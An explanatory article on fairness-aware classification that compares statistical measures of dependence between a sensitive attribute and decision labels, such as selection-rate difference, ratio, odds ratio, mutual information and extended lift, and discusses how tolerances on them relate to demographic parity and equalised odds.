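# Measuring discrimination as statistical dependence between a sensitive attribute and a class label, and setting an acceptable level of it

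## What does it mean to measure discrimination as dependence?

Fairness-aware classification is the branch of machine learning for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, that ought not to depend on a characteristic like sex or ethnicity. Researchers often turn this moral or legal demand into a statistical one by measuring how strongly the favourable outcome depends on the characteristic, and they call the result "discrimination". Some methods aim to bring this dependence to zero, while others accept it up to a stated limit, the tolerance. Both approaches go back to papers that computer scientists in Pisa and Eindhoven published from 2008 onwards.

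### Classifiers, labels and sensitive attributes

A classifier is a function that takes facts about a case and returns one of a few categories. For a loan application, the facts might include income, credit history and address, and the categories might be "grant" and "refuse". Engineers usually build a classifier by running a training algorithm on past cases with recorded outcomes, and the algorithm finds patterns that connect the facts with the outcome. The recorded outcome is the class label, and the category the classifier returns is the predicted label. When there are two possible labels, the favourable one is the one an applicant would want. A classifier's accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted label matches the class label.

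A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic that should make no difference to the decision. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan tie the term to categories with a history of unjustified and systematic ill-treatment, and point to those that US law protects, such as race, sex, religion and disability. The Eindhoven papers use a single sensitive attribute with two values, one for the favoured group and one for the group that the analyst suspects was disadvantaged. The analyst has to decide which group is which before measuring discrimination.

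### The selection-rate difference

Two attributes are statistically independent if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. For sex and hiring, that means men and women have the same chance of getting the job. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, define discrimination as the distance from that equality:

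$$\text{disc} = P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{favoured group}) - P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{other group})$$

Each term on the right is a selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable label, so the expression is the selection-rate difference. It is zero under independence, positive when the favoured group has the higher rate, and negative when the other group does.

Kamiran and Calders illustrate the definition with ten invented job applicants, five men and five women. Their outcomes, grouped by the kind of job they applied for, were as follows.

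| Job type | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Healthcare | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Education | no applicants | 0 of 3 |
| All | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The difference is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. (Points, because the women's rate is half the men's, so in relative terms a woman is 50% less likely to get a job.)

The same figure follows from the textbook definition of independence, under which the chance of two things together equals the product of their separate chances. Half the applicants are men and six in ten applicants got a job, so independence would make hired men 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the table. They are in fact 40%. In general,

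$$\text{disc} = \frac{P(\text{favoured, favourable}) - P(\text{favoured})\,P(\text{favourable})}{P(\text{favoured})\,P(\text{other})}$$

which here gives (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. The numerator vanishes exactly when group and label are independent. With two groups and two labels, then, "no selection-rate difference" and "statistical independence" are the same condition. With three ethnic groups a single difference no longer covers it.

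Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as a difference in selection rates because a statistician with hiring data would test whether the two proportions differ by more than chance. The difference is the numerator of the usual test statistic. The test alone shows only whether a gap exists, while the difference also shows how large it is. They concede that one could argue just as well for a ratio or a measure from information theory.

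### Dependence in the record and dependence in the predictions

Kamiran and Calders give two definitions with the same formula. The first uses the class labels to measure discrimination in past decisions, and the second uses the predicted labels to measure discrimination in the decisions a classifier would make next. Either number can be larger than the other.

For example, suppose someone trains a classifier on the ten applicants using only job type. The best simple rule is to accept everyone who applied for a board or healthcare job and reject everyone who applied in education. This rule matches the employer's decision for nine of the ten applicants; the exception is a man the employer rejected for a healthcare job. It accepts all five men and two of the five women, so the gap between men and women grows from 40 points in the class labels to 60 in the predicted labels, even though the rule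 doesn't use sex.

On real data, the gap can also be smaller in a classifier's predictions than in the recorded labels. Kamiran and Calders used a US census file of 48,842 people in which the favourable label is an income above $50,000. The gap between men and women was 19.45 points in the recorded labels and 16.48 points in the predictions of a decision tree, a classifier that sorts cases through a series of simple questions. Neither number determines the other, so a statement that "the discrimination is 16 points" means little unless the reader knows which labels were used.

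### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not help

Removing the sensitive attribute from the data before training does not prevent discrimination. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains why with the example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans to predict who will have trouble repaying. The data include postcodes but nothing about skin colour. People from one postcode defaulted often, so the system marks that postcode as risky. If most of the people who live there belong to one ethnic group, refusals fall mainly on that group. Researchers call this redundant encoding, meaning that other columns carry the same information as the removed one.

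A dataset can reveal a sensitive attribute even if each of its other features is only weakly correlated with it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States were slightly correlated with being female. One such feature hardly helps to guess a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains so many that together they allow a fairly accurate guess. If the sensitive attribute is removed, a training algorithm that would have used it can therefore usually reconstruct it from the remaining features and produce practically the same classifier.

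Kamiran and Calders measured the effect on four data sets by training a decision tree with and without the sensitive attribute. The figures are percentage-point differences in predicted selection rates.

| Data set | With the attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| US census income | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| US communities and crime | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

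In the Dutch data, where the label is a prestigious occupation, deletion halved the gap to almost 18 points. In the other three datasets it changed the gap by about two points at most, and in the US income data the gap grew very slightly.

How much deleting the sensitive attribute achieves probably depends on how well the other columns predict it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to make this prediction. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the US income data, the score was 0.93 for sex and 0.99 for marital status. On Compas, a set of records about criminal defendants, it was only 0.69 for ethnicity.

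They then relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the income training data as low earners, trained a classifier without the sex column, and tested it on unaltered data. Before the relabelling, the classifier correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. Afterwards the gap was 21 points, and it reached 55 when they relabelled all the high-earning women. Relabelling African-American defendants in the Compas data in the same way produced no significant change, even at the highest rate of relabelling. The unfair labels affected the predictions through the substitute columns, so they had little effect where those columns were weak substitutes.

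One could also delete the substitutes. Kamiran and Calders tried this as a baseline, dropping sex and then the columns most correlated with it, and both the gap and the accuracy fell. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes the same loss of accuracy in consumer lending, where ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can all act as proxies. He adds that an overall correlation can miss a proxy. For example, a yes-or-no feature might be "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. Its overall correlation with the group is small, but every "yes" identifies a member with certainty.

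### A quantity, not a legal finding

British car insurance is a current example of the postcode problem. *Discriminatory pricing*, a study by the charity Citizens Advice, estimated that people of colour paid perhaps £250 a year more, because prices were higher on average in areas where large communities of colour live. The National's *Ethnic minority drivers in UK pay more for car insurance* (2022) reported the insurers' association's reply that its members never use ethnicity, and that two people in the same postcode pay the same premium if all other rating factors are equal. Both claims can be true if, as the charity's press release on Wired-Gov says, everyone in such a postcode pays the higher price.

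Citizens Advice and the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), disagree about the reason for the difference. Citizens Advice checked crime, deprivation, traffic accidents and population density and found that these could not account for it. *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates* (Croucher, 2025) reports that the FCA later said some areas with a larger minority ethnic population could be paying more, but that higher claims costs explained most of the difference. Computing the dependence does not require settling this dispute and does not settle it.

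In this literature, "discrimination" is a quantity, and its formula includes none of the reasons and justifications that a court weighs before finding discrimination. Among the ten applicants, the gap is 40 points, yet within each job type for which both sexes applied, the women did at least as well as the men. Whether job type excuses the gap depends on the employer and on why women applied where they did. Kamiran and Calders write that a correlation between sex and the label is often acceptable, ethically and legally, when other attributes explain it. Their example is an insurer that turns away more men because more men have had several accidents.

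### Searching past decisions: the Pisa group

The Pisa researchers wanted to help auditors and regulators find discrimination in past decisions by people or machines. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) introduced the approach, and *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini) developed it in detail. The researchers look for classification rules of the form "if a record meets these conditions, it carries this label". A rule's confidence is the share of records meeting its conditions that carry the label.

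Their leading example uses invented credit records from New York. Among all the records from the city, 25% carry the label "bad credit", so the rule "lives in New York, therefore bad credit" has a confidence of 0.25. Adding the condition "black" raises the confidence to 0.75. The ratio of the two is what Ruggieri and colleagues call the extended lift:

$$\text{extended lift} = \frac{\text{confidence with the sensitive condition}}{\text{confidence without it}} = \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3$$

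The method then leaves the analyst to choose a number α, which the authors describe as a limit on the "acceptable level of discrimination". A rule is α-protective if its extended lift is below α and α-discriminatory otherwise. The New York rule just counts as discriminatory at α = 3 but would pass at α = 4. α is thus a tolerance for discrimination, and the authors say explicitly that it marks the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination.

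The ratio compares black applicants with everyone in the city, rather than with white applicants alone. The base rule includes black residents, which brings the two confidences closer together. If black applicants made up a fifth of the records, the rate among all the others would have to be 12.5% for the city-wide rate to be 25%. Black applicants would then receive the bad label six times as often as the rest, even though the extended lift would be 3.

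The ratio also depends on which label one looks at. In a file of 1,000 German bank customers, Ruggieri and colleagues found a context, people without a checking account who wanted to buy a used car, in which 96.3% had good credit. Among the women in it who were not single the figure was 84.6%. For the label "good" the extended lift is 0.88, which looks harmless. For "bad" it is 15.4% over 3.7%, or 4.15. The authors therefore define a stricter version, strong α-protection, that requires both ratios to stay below α. (The gap in points between these two rates is 11.7 whichever label one takes.)

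The search goes through every combination of conditions that occurs often enough, so it can find discrimination that a single overall figure hides. A bank may treat women and men alike overall and still turn down older women who want a car loan. But the search also produces an enormous number of rules, many of which rest on very few people. When Ruggieri and colleagues admitted rules that held for as few as three customers in a thousand, they found 20 million rules with a sensitive condition in the German file. One of their most striking finds, an extended lift of 9 for older people with large savings, comes from a context of 18 customers. Two of the 18 had bad credit, and both were over 52.

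The group also dealt with files in which the sensitive attribute is missing, using the postcode instead. Suppose 95% of the records from the New York neighbourhood 10451 carry the bad label, and the census shows that 80% of the people there are black. Out of 100 residents, at most five have good credit, so at least 75 of the 80 black residents, or 93.75%, have bad credit. Compared with the city's 25%, that is an extended lift of at least 3.75, which the analyst can calculate without any individual records of race. But at least 15 of the 20 other residents have bad credit too, so the figure measures a burden on the neighbourhood and cannot show that the lender treats black and white neighbours differently. Ruggieri and colleagues note that a rule with a sensitive condition is not necessarily evidence of discriminatory actions.

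### Training new classifiers: the Eindhoven group

In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy assumed that past decisions were suspect and asked how to train a classifier on them without reproducing any discrimination in them. They aimed for an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute, so their target for dependence was zero. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini also examined classifiers trained on biased decisions and corrected the discriminatory rules.

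Kamiran and Calders, whose 2011 article extends the earlier Eindhoven work, describe three situations in which someone might want independence. In the first, an employment bureau has years of records in which companies favoured white men for senior posts, and a classifier trained on those records would continue to favour them. In the second, which involves no injustice, several researchers survey hospital patients and one is quicker than the others to write down "anxious", so a classifier would label people in that researcher's region as anxious. In the third, the labels are correct, but a bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage in an emergency. If family support varies with ethnicity, ethnicity is a useful substitute for it. Using ethnicity would improve the bank's forecasts but would still be illegal.

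The same formula serves a different purpose in the employment bureau's case than in the bank's. For the bureau, requiring independence can be seen as repairing faulty data. Nothing is faulty in the bank's case, so independence is a constraint that society imposes even though it reduces accuracy somewhat.

Kamiran and Calders then state three assumptions that they call strong. They take the aim to be the most accurate classifier among those with no selection-rate difference, and they measure accuracy against the recorded labels. They admit that using these labels is debatable when a biased process produced them. They reply that any alternative would require guessing which people the process had mislabelled, and that the evaluation would then favour whichever algorithm relied on the same guess.

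They also want the finished classifier to work without the sensitive attribute. A classifier with access to it could close the gap by directly favouring the disadvantaged group, which may be hard to defend for anyone legally answerable for the decisions. It also seems contradictory to consult a person's sex to make sure that sex plays no role. The methods still need the attribute during training, whether they change some of the training labels or give some cases more weight. Measuring the gap also requires the attribute, or at least an estimate of it. A lender that has neither collected nor estimated its applicants' ethnicity cannot compute the difference in selection rates between ethnic groups.

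Their remaining assumption is that the classifier should assign about as many favourable labels as the training data contain, since a bank has only so much to lend and a university only so many places. Without this assumption, an employer could reach a gap of zero by hiring nobody. In the example, the employer had hired four men and two women, so the classifier should also select six of the ten applicants. With five men and five women, a gap of zero then requires three of each. At least two predictions must therefore contradict the class labels, and both count as errors in the accuracy score, even if the employer rejected the third woman only because of her sex.

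## Which number should express the dependence?

The selection-rate difference is one of several measures of dependence. With two groups and two labels, all the usual measures take their "no dependence" value when both groups have the same selection rate, so the choice among them hardly matters if the aim is no dependence at all. It matters once someone sets a tolerance above zero, because different measures can rank two unequal outcomes differently by severity.

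### Seven measures of the same table

Let $p_1$ be the favoured group's selection rate, $p_2$ the other group's, $p$ the overall selection rate, and $q$ the favoured group's share of people. For the ten job applicants of Kamiran and Calders, with men as the favoured group, $p_1 = 0.8$, $p_2 = 0.4$, $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$.

| Measure | Formula | Range | No dependence | Ten applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
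| Difference | $p_1 - p_2$ | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ratio (lower rate over higher) | $p_2 / p_1$ | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Odds ratio | $\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$ | 0 to ∞ | 1 | 6 |
| Covariance | $q(1-q)(p_1-p_2)$ | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Correlation | covariance $/\sqrt{q(1-q)\,p(1-p)}$ | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Mutual information | $\sum P(s,y)\log\frac{P(s,y)}{P(s)P(y)}$ | 0 to 1 bit | 0 | 0.12 bits |
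| Normalised difference | $(p_1-p_2)/d_{\max}$ | at most 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The odds of getting a job are the number of people hired for each person rejected. The employer hired four men and rejected one, so the men's odds are 4. It hired two women and rejected three, so the women's odds are 2/3. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 2/3, which is 6. The men were twice as likely as the women to get a job, but people easily misread the ratio as meaning they were six times as likely.

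The covariance is the share of hired men in the whole table minus the share that independence would predict, here 40% − 30%. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two attributes gives the correlation. Both depend on group sizes, unlike the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio. If the selection rates stay at 80% and 40% but the disadvantaged group makes up only 1% of the applicants, the correlation drops from 0.41 to 0.10. A fixed tolerance on correlation is therefore much laxer for a small minority than for a large one.

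Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's group reduces the uncertainty about that person's label. The sum in the formula runs over the four combinations of group $s$ and label $y$. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) call it the prejudice index in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, where "prejudice" means statistical dependence. They use natural logarithms, which give 0.086 for the ten applicants; logarithms to base 2 give the 0.12 bits in the table. The initial uncertainty about whether an applicant gets a job is 0.97 bits, so knowing the applicant's sex removes about an eighth of it. Kamishima and colleagues also define a normalised index that runs from 0 to 1. They divide the mutual information by the geometric mean of the uncertainty about the label and the uncertainty about the group, which gives 0.13 here.

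Mutual information has no sign, so it would be the same if the employer had hired 80% of the women and 40% of the men. When the dependence is weak, the prejudice index is roughly half the square of the correlation, so halving the gap cuts the index to about a quarter. A tolerance as small as 0.01 on the index allows a gap of 14 percentage points when the two groups are equally large and the overall selection rate is 50%.

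### Adjusting for how many people get the favourable label

The last measure in the table comes from Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*. She divides the difference by the largest difference that is possible at the same overall selection rate:

$$d_{\max} = \min\left(\frac{p}{q},\ \frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)$$

The gap is largest when every member of the favoured group is chosen before anyone else. Žliobaitė compares this to an evacuation of the Titanic in which all first-class passengers have priority over all third-class passengers, and the boats take as many people as they can hold. With six jobs for the ten applicants, all five men and one woman would be hired. The gap would be 100% − 20% = 80 percentage points, so the actual gap of 40 is half the maximum.

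She makes the adjustment because the plain difference changes with the cut-off, the score above which a classifier gives the favourable label. She trained a logistic regression, a classifier that outputs a probability, on the US census income data and moved the cut-off from 0 to 1. The plain difference between men and women was small near both ends of the range and zero at the ends themselves, where the classifier accepted everyone or nobody, even though it ranked people in the same order throughout. The normalised difference stayed roughly flat over much of the range.

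The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a classifier has increased discrimination. Žliobaitė trained three kinds of classifier with sex as an input and without correcting for discrimination.

| Labels | Overall selection rate | Difference (points) | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 24.7% | 19.9 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression | 20.2% | 18.3 | 0.61 |
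| Decision tree | 19.6% | 17.9 | 0.62 |
| Naive Bayes | 15.4% | 13.5 | 0.60 |

All three classifiers discriminate less than the recorded labels when measured by the plain difference, but more when measured by the normalised difference. Žliobaitė concludes that a classifier trained on discriminatory data without safeguards amplifies the discrimination. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's supports her conclusion. Calculated from her numbers, it was about 36% in the recorded labels and about 30% in the logistic regression's predictions. The plain difference fell because the classifiers gave fewer people the favourable label, which probably also explains some of the drop in the gap that Kamiran and Calders found with a decision tree on the same census file.

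The adjustment is unnecessary when the number of favourable labels is fixed, and Kamiran and Calders assume that it roughly is. Žliobaitė agrees that the plain difference gives a fair comparison in that case.

### A tolerance on one measure is not a tolerance on another

Two employers each have equal numbers of applicants from two groups. The first hires 80% of the favoured group and 64% of the other. The second hires 5% and 4%.

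| Measure | 80% and 64% | 5% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 16 points | 1 point |
| Ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 1.26 |
| Correlation | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Mutual information | 0.023 bits | 0.0004 bits |
| Normalised difference | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The two employers are equal by the ratio and far apart by every other measure. The conversion between ratio and difference shows why:

$$p_1 - p_2 = (1 - \text{ratio}) \times p_1$$

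A minimum ratio of 0.8 allows a gap of up to one fifth of the favoured group's selection rate. That is 16 percentage points when the rate is 80%, 10 points at 50% and 1 point at 5%.

Researchers often apply a minimum ratio of 0.8, borrowed from the US four-fifths rule for employment, alongside a maximum difference of 0.1. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses both, and describes the 0.1 as a research convention and the 0.8 as a rule of thumb. The two limits coincide only if the favoured group's selection rate is 50%. Above that, the difference is the stricter test. For example, rates of 80% and 68% pass on the ratio (0.85) but fail on the difference (12 points). Below 50%, the ratio is stricter, and rates of 20% and 12% fail on the ratio (0.6) but pass on the difference (8 points). If the favoured group's rate is under 10%, an employer who hired nobody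 from the other group would still pass the difference test.

Using the same symbol for a ratio tolerance and a difference tolerance can hide the fact that they are not equally strict. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) defines one criterion as a ratio of at least 1 − ε and another as a difference of at most ε. Selection rates that meet the ratio criterion also meet the difference criterion with the same ε, because the favoured group's rate cannot be more than 1. The reverse does not hold. At ε = 0.2, selection rates of 20% and 0% meet the difference criterion, but their ratio is 0, below the required 0.8.

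The odds ratio and the difference in selection rates can rank two cases in opposite order. Selection rates of 60% and 40% have an odds ratio of 2.25 and a difference of 20 percentage points, while rates of 5% and 1% have an odds ratio of 5.2 and a difference of 4 points. A regulator who capped the odds ratio at 3 would approve the 20-point difference and reject the 4-point one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) state in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* that an odds ratio closer to 1 does not imply a smaller difference.

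The difference and the ratio between groups' rates can also lead to opposite conclusions about real systems. *FairLens* (2026) is a benchmark that counts adverse outcomes when vision-language models, which take images and text as input, make decisions in areas such as healthcare and hiring. For the model InternVL3, the adverse rates of racial groups in healthcare differed by only 0.8 points, but the rate for Black people was 9 times the rate for Asian people, which implies rates of about 0.9% and 0.1%. For LLaMA-3.2-Vision, the gap between the sexes in healthcare was 11.8 points, but the higher rate was only 1.3 times the lower one, because both were high. A limit of 10 points on the gap passes the first model and fails the second, while a limit of 2 on the ratio does the reverse. The benchmark therefore reports both gaps and ratios.

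### Counting acceptances or rejections

The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. Counted by acceptances, both employers have a ratio of 0.8. But the employer who hires 80% and 64% rejects 20% and 36%, and the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.56. The employer who hires 5% and 4% rejects 95% and 96%, which gives a ratio of 0.99.

The other measures in the table indicate the same strength of dependence when one counts rejections. The difference, covariance and correlation only change sign, and the odds ratio turns into its reciprocal (6 becomes 1/6). Mutual information stays the same, and so does the normalised difference if one puts the group with more rejections first in the queue.

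The ratio can depend heavily on which outcome is counted, as the racial gap of InternVL3 shows. For the adverse outcome, the lower rate is a ninth of the higher, a ratio of 0.11, but for avoiding that outcome, the rates are about 99.1% and 99.9%, a ratio of 0.99. Anyone who sets a tolerance on a ratio must therefore also state which outcome it applies to and whether that outcome is good or bad for the person. Ruggieri and colleagues met the same problem with the extended lift, and their strong α-protection addresses it by requiring both labels to pass.

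There is a sensible argument for basing the ratio on the rarer outcome. If a firm hires one applicant in fifty, nearly everyone is rejected, so it makes sense to compare how often each group is hired. If a bank opens an account for almost anyone who asks, a group that is refused five times as often as another has a complaint even though 95% of its members get an account. But if the groups differ in size, always using the rarer outcome can make the ratio jump when the overall selection rate passes 50%. Suppose the favoured group makes up 90% of the applicants. Selection rates of 52% and 30% put the overall rate just below 50%, and the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.58. Rates of 53% and 31% put it just above 50%, so the rule switches to rejections and the ratio becomes 0.68, although the gap between the groups is still 22 percentage points.

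### Reasons for choosing the difference, and reasons against

Kamiran and Calders choose the difference for its link with statistical tests and for its clear, intuitive meaning. A statistician can also test whether the true gap exceeds a nonzero tolerance $d_0$ by subtracting $d_0$ from the observed gap. This makes the difference a reasonable choice but not the only one, since statisticians have tests for ratios and odds ratios too.

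The difference is easy to interpret as a number of people. A gap of 16 points means that 16 more of every hundred applicants from the disadvantaged group would have been successful at the favoured group's rate. For the employer who hires 5% of one group and 4% of the other, it is one more in every hundred. The difference is therefore the natural measure if the aim is to limit how many people miss out.

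However, the argument assumes, as Kamiran and Calders state, that there are plenty of data and that none of the proportions is extreme. The second assumption matters when setting a tolerance. A difference of 10 points and a ratio of 0.8 are similarly strict when selection rates are in the middle of the range, but not when they are near zero, where a small difference may hide a group's almost complete exclusion. The ratio is better suited to scarce goods, such as senior posts or places at a selective university, because it compares the groups' chances with each other even when both are small.

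Unlike the ratio of selection rates, the odds ratio shows the same degree of dependence whether one counts acceptances or rejections. It also has no ceiling at any selection rate. If the favoured group's rate is 90%, no other group can have twice that rate, but it can always have twice the odds. However, few people have an intuition for odds, so a tolerance of, say, 1.5 is hard to justify to the people it affects.

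The main advantage of covariance and correlation is convenience. They apply unchanged to a sensitive attribute such as age, and a training algorithm can handle a limit on covariance more easily than a limit on the difference between yes-or-no decisions. Mutual information applies to any number of groups and labels and is zero only when the attribute and label are independent. But it is a poor basis for a tolerance that people are supposed to understand, because they can't tell from a number of bits how many applicants lost out.

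The normalised difference is the right choice for Žliobaitė's purpose of comparing classifiers that select different numbers of people. It is less suitable as a limit on harm. If the overall selection rate is 4.5% and the groups are of equal size, the largest possible gap is 9 points, so a gap of one point gives a normalised difference of 0.11. An employer who hires 55% of one group and 45% of the other has a normalised difference of 0.10, although ten times as many people per hundred miss out because of the gap.

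### Attributes measured on a scale

Age and income have no groups to compare unless the analyst creates them. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, define independence for any kind of sensitive attribute as an equal chance of a favourable prediction at every value of the attribute. Ordinary correlation can miss a violation because it only measures a tendency to rise or fall. Suppose an employer hires 20% of applicants aged 25, 60% of those aged 45 and 20% of those aged 65, with equally many applicants of each age. The correlation between age and hiring is zero. Maximal correlation solves this problem by taking the highest correlation obtainable under any transformation of the two attributes. It runs from 0 to 1, is 0 only under independence, and is 0.4 in this example. For two groups and two labels, it equals the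 absolute value of the ordinary correlation. With real data, the analyst can only approximate the search over all transformations.

### Three or more groups

Three groups give three pairwise differences, but a tolerance needs a single number. Kamiran and Calders merge everyone outside the disadvantaged group into one group, which leaves only one difference. This works if the analyst knows in advance which group to worry about. Otherwise, someone must choose how to summarize the differences. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected the summaries that papers and software tools use, including the largest gap between any two groups, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, the largest gap from the average, and the average gap from the average.

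These summaries can differ several-fold. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants in three groups of 500, 400 and 100, with selection rates of 60%, 50% and 20%. The overall selection rate is 52%.

| Summary | Points |
|---|---|
| Largest gap between two groups | 40 |
| Smallest group compared with everyone else | 36 |
| Largest gap from the average of the three rates | 23 |
| Each group compared with everyone else, averaged | 18 |
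| Gap from the overall rate, weighted by group size | 8 |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the employer fails on every line except the last. The weighted sum is low because nine tenths of the applicants are in groups whose rates are close to the overall rate. If the employer had rejected all 100 members of the smallest group, the weighted sum would still be only 10 points. A size-weighted summary therefore does little to protect small minorities, who are often the people the measurement is meant to protect.

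*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compares each group with everyone else, subtracts from each gap the part that chance could explain, and averages the results with equal weight for every group. Mutual information does not require choosing how to combine the gaps into one number. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, extends the approach of Kamishima and colleagues to several sensitive attributes at once and to more than two labels.

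Using the largest gap keeps any group's disadvantage from being hidden in an average, but this gap tends to grow with the number of groups.

Splitting groups into subgroups can widen the largest gap in selection rates or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. A group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup has a rate at least as high as the group's, and at least one has a rate at least as low. Suppose the selection rate is 70% for men in ethnic group A and women in group B, and 30% for women in A and men in B, with equal numbers in all four combinations. Men and women then both have a rate of 50%, and so do A and B, yet the largest gap among the four combinations is 40 percentage points. *APFEx* (2025), a method for training classifiers with several sensitive attributes, accordingly measures the largest gap within each attribute separately from the largest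 gap among the combinations.

The other reason is chance. A rate computed from few people is unreliable, and the largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of these rates. If 5,000 people all had the same 80% chance of selection and were divided into five groups of 1,000, the largest gap would average about 3 points. If they were divided into a hundred groups of 50, it would average about 28 points, although the true gap is zero in both cases. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal groups and found that every summary they examined overstated the true disparity, by more as the number of groups increased. They point out that the steady increase comes from dividing a fixed population equally. The measured disparity can be just as misleading for an attribute with a few groups of very uneven size as for one with many equal groups.

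Combining attributes soon produces tiny groups. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations. In the US census income data, Lum and colleagues found that many groups defined by race and a ten-year age band contain only one person. The selection rate of such a group is either 0% or 100%, so if two of these groups have different outcomes, the largest gap is 100 percentage points.

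A tolerance on the largest gap is therefore harder to meet for an attribute with many categories than for sex, even if the employer treats everyone alike. Leaving out the small groups would avoid the problem but would ignore the people in them. Lum and colleagues prefer the variance of the rates across groups because its error can be estimated and subtracted. On average, the observed variance exceeds the true variance by the mean of the groups' sampling variances. The corrected figure no longer grows merely because there are more groups, but it is in squared units, so a tolerance on it would be about as hard to explain to a job applicant as one expressed in bits.

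## How does a tolerance on dependence differ from demographic parity and equalised odds?

Most papers on fair classification use demographic parity or equalised odds as their requirement. Demographic parity is a tolerance of zero applied to a classifier's predictions, so a positive tolerance is an approximate version of it. Equalised odds instead compares people only with others who have the same class label, so a classifier can satisfy it perfectly and still select 50% of one group and 30% of another.

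### Demographic parity as a tolerance of zero

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) describe demographic parity as the requirement that a decision be independent of the sensitive attribute. Other papers call it statistical parity, group fairness or independence. For two groups, demographic parity means that the difference between their selection rates is zero, which was also the Eindhoven group's target in 2009.

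A positive tolerance ε relaxes the condition to

$$|P(\text{selected} \mid \text{favoured group}) - P(\text{selected} \mid \text{other group})| \le \varepsilon$$

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) already defines statistical parity "up to bias ε". The bias is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' chances of each outcome. With only two outcomes, this is the absolute difference in selection rates. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also relaxes demographic parity, by setting a minimum ratio of selection rates.

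The same relaxation works for numerical predictions, such as salaries. Strict demographic parity then requires every group to have the same distribution of predictions. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) instead limits the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' distributions to ε. Roughly, this distance is how far one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's.

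*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) allows a tolerance because perfect parity is rarely achievable in practice. The group sizes alone can rule it out. If seven women and ten men apply for jobs, for example, their selection rates are equal only if the employer hires everybody or nobody.

Approximate demographic parity is a condition on predictions, whereas in their early Eindhoven work Kamiran and Calders also measure dependence in the class labels. An auditor can therefore apply a tolerance to an employer's past decisions without any classifier. In the class labels, a group's selection rate is its base rate, so the dependence is the difference in base rates.

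Kamiran and Calders also keep the sign of the gap. If a classifier selects 30% of men and 50% of women, and men are the favoured group, the gap is −20 points. That passes a limit of "at most 10 points" but fails a limit of 10 points in either direction. They admit that it may seem counter-intuitive to count a classifier with a large negative gap as optimal, but they argue that reversing the gap sacrifices even more accuracy than removing it.

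A tolerance approach also differs in treating the size of the gap as a quantity to trade against accuracy. A classifier is optimal here if no other classifier does better on one of the two without doing worse on the other. Many classifiers can meet this definition, and setting a tolerance means choosing among them, whereas strict demographic parity requires a gap of zero.

### Equalised odds and equal opportunity

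Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as an alternative to demographic parity. It requires the predicted label to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same class label. Writing $Y$ for the class label and $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, with 1 as the favourable value, the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\ \text{favoured group}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\ \text{other group}), \qquad y = 0, 1$$

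For $y = 1$, each side is a true positive rate (TPR), the share of people with a favourable class label whom the classifier selects. For $y = 0$, each side is a false positive rate (FPR), the share of people with an unfavourable class label whom it selects. In lending, where the class label records whether someone repaid, the TPR is the share of repayers who would get a loan and the FPR is the share of defaulters who would get one.

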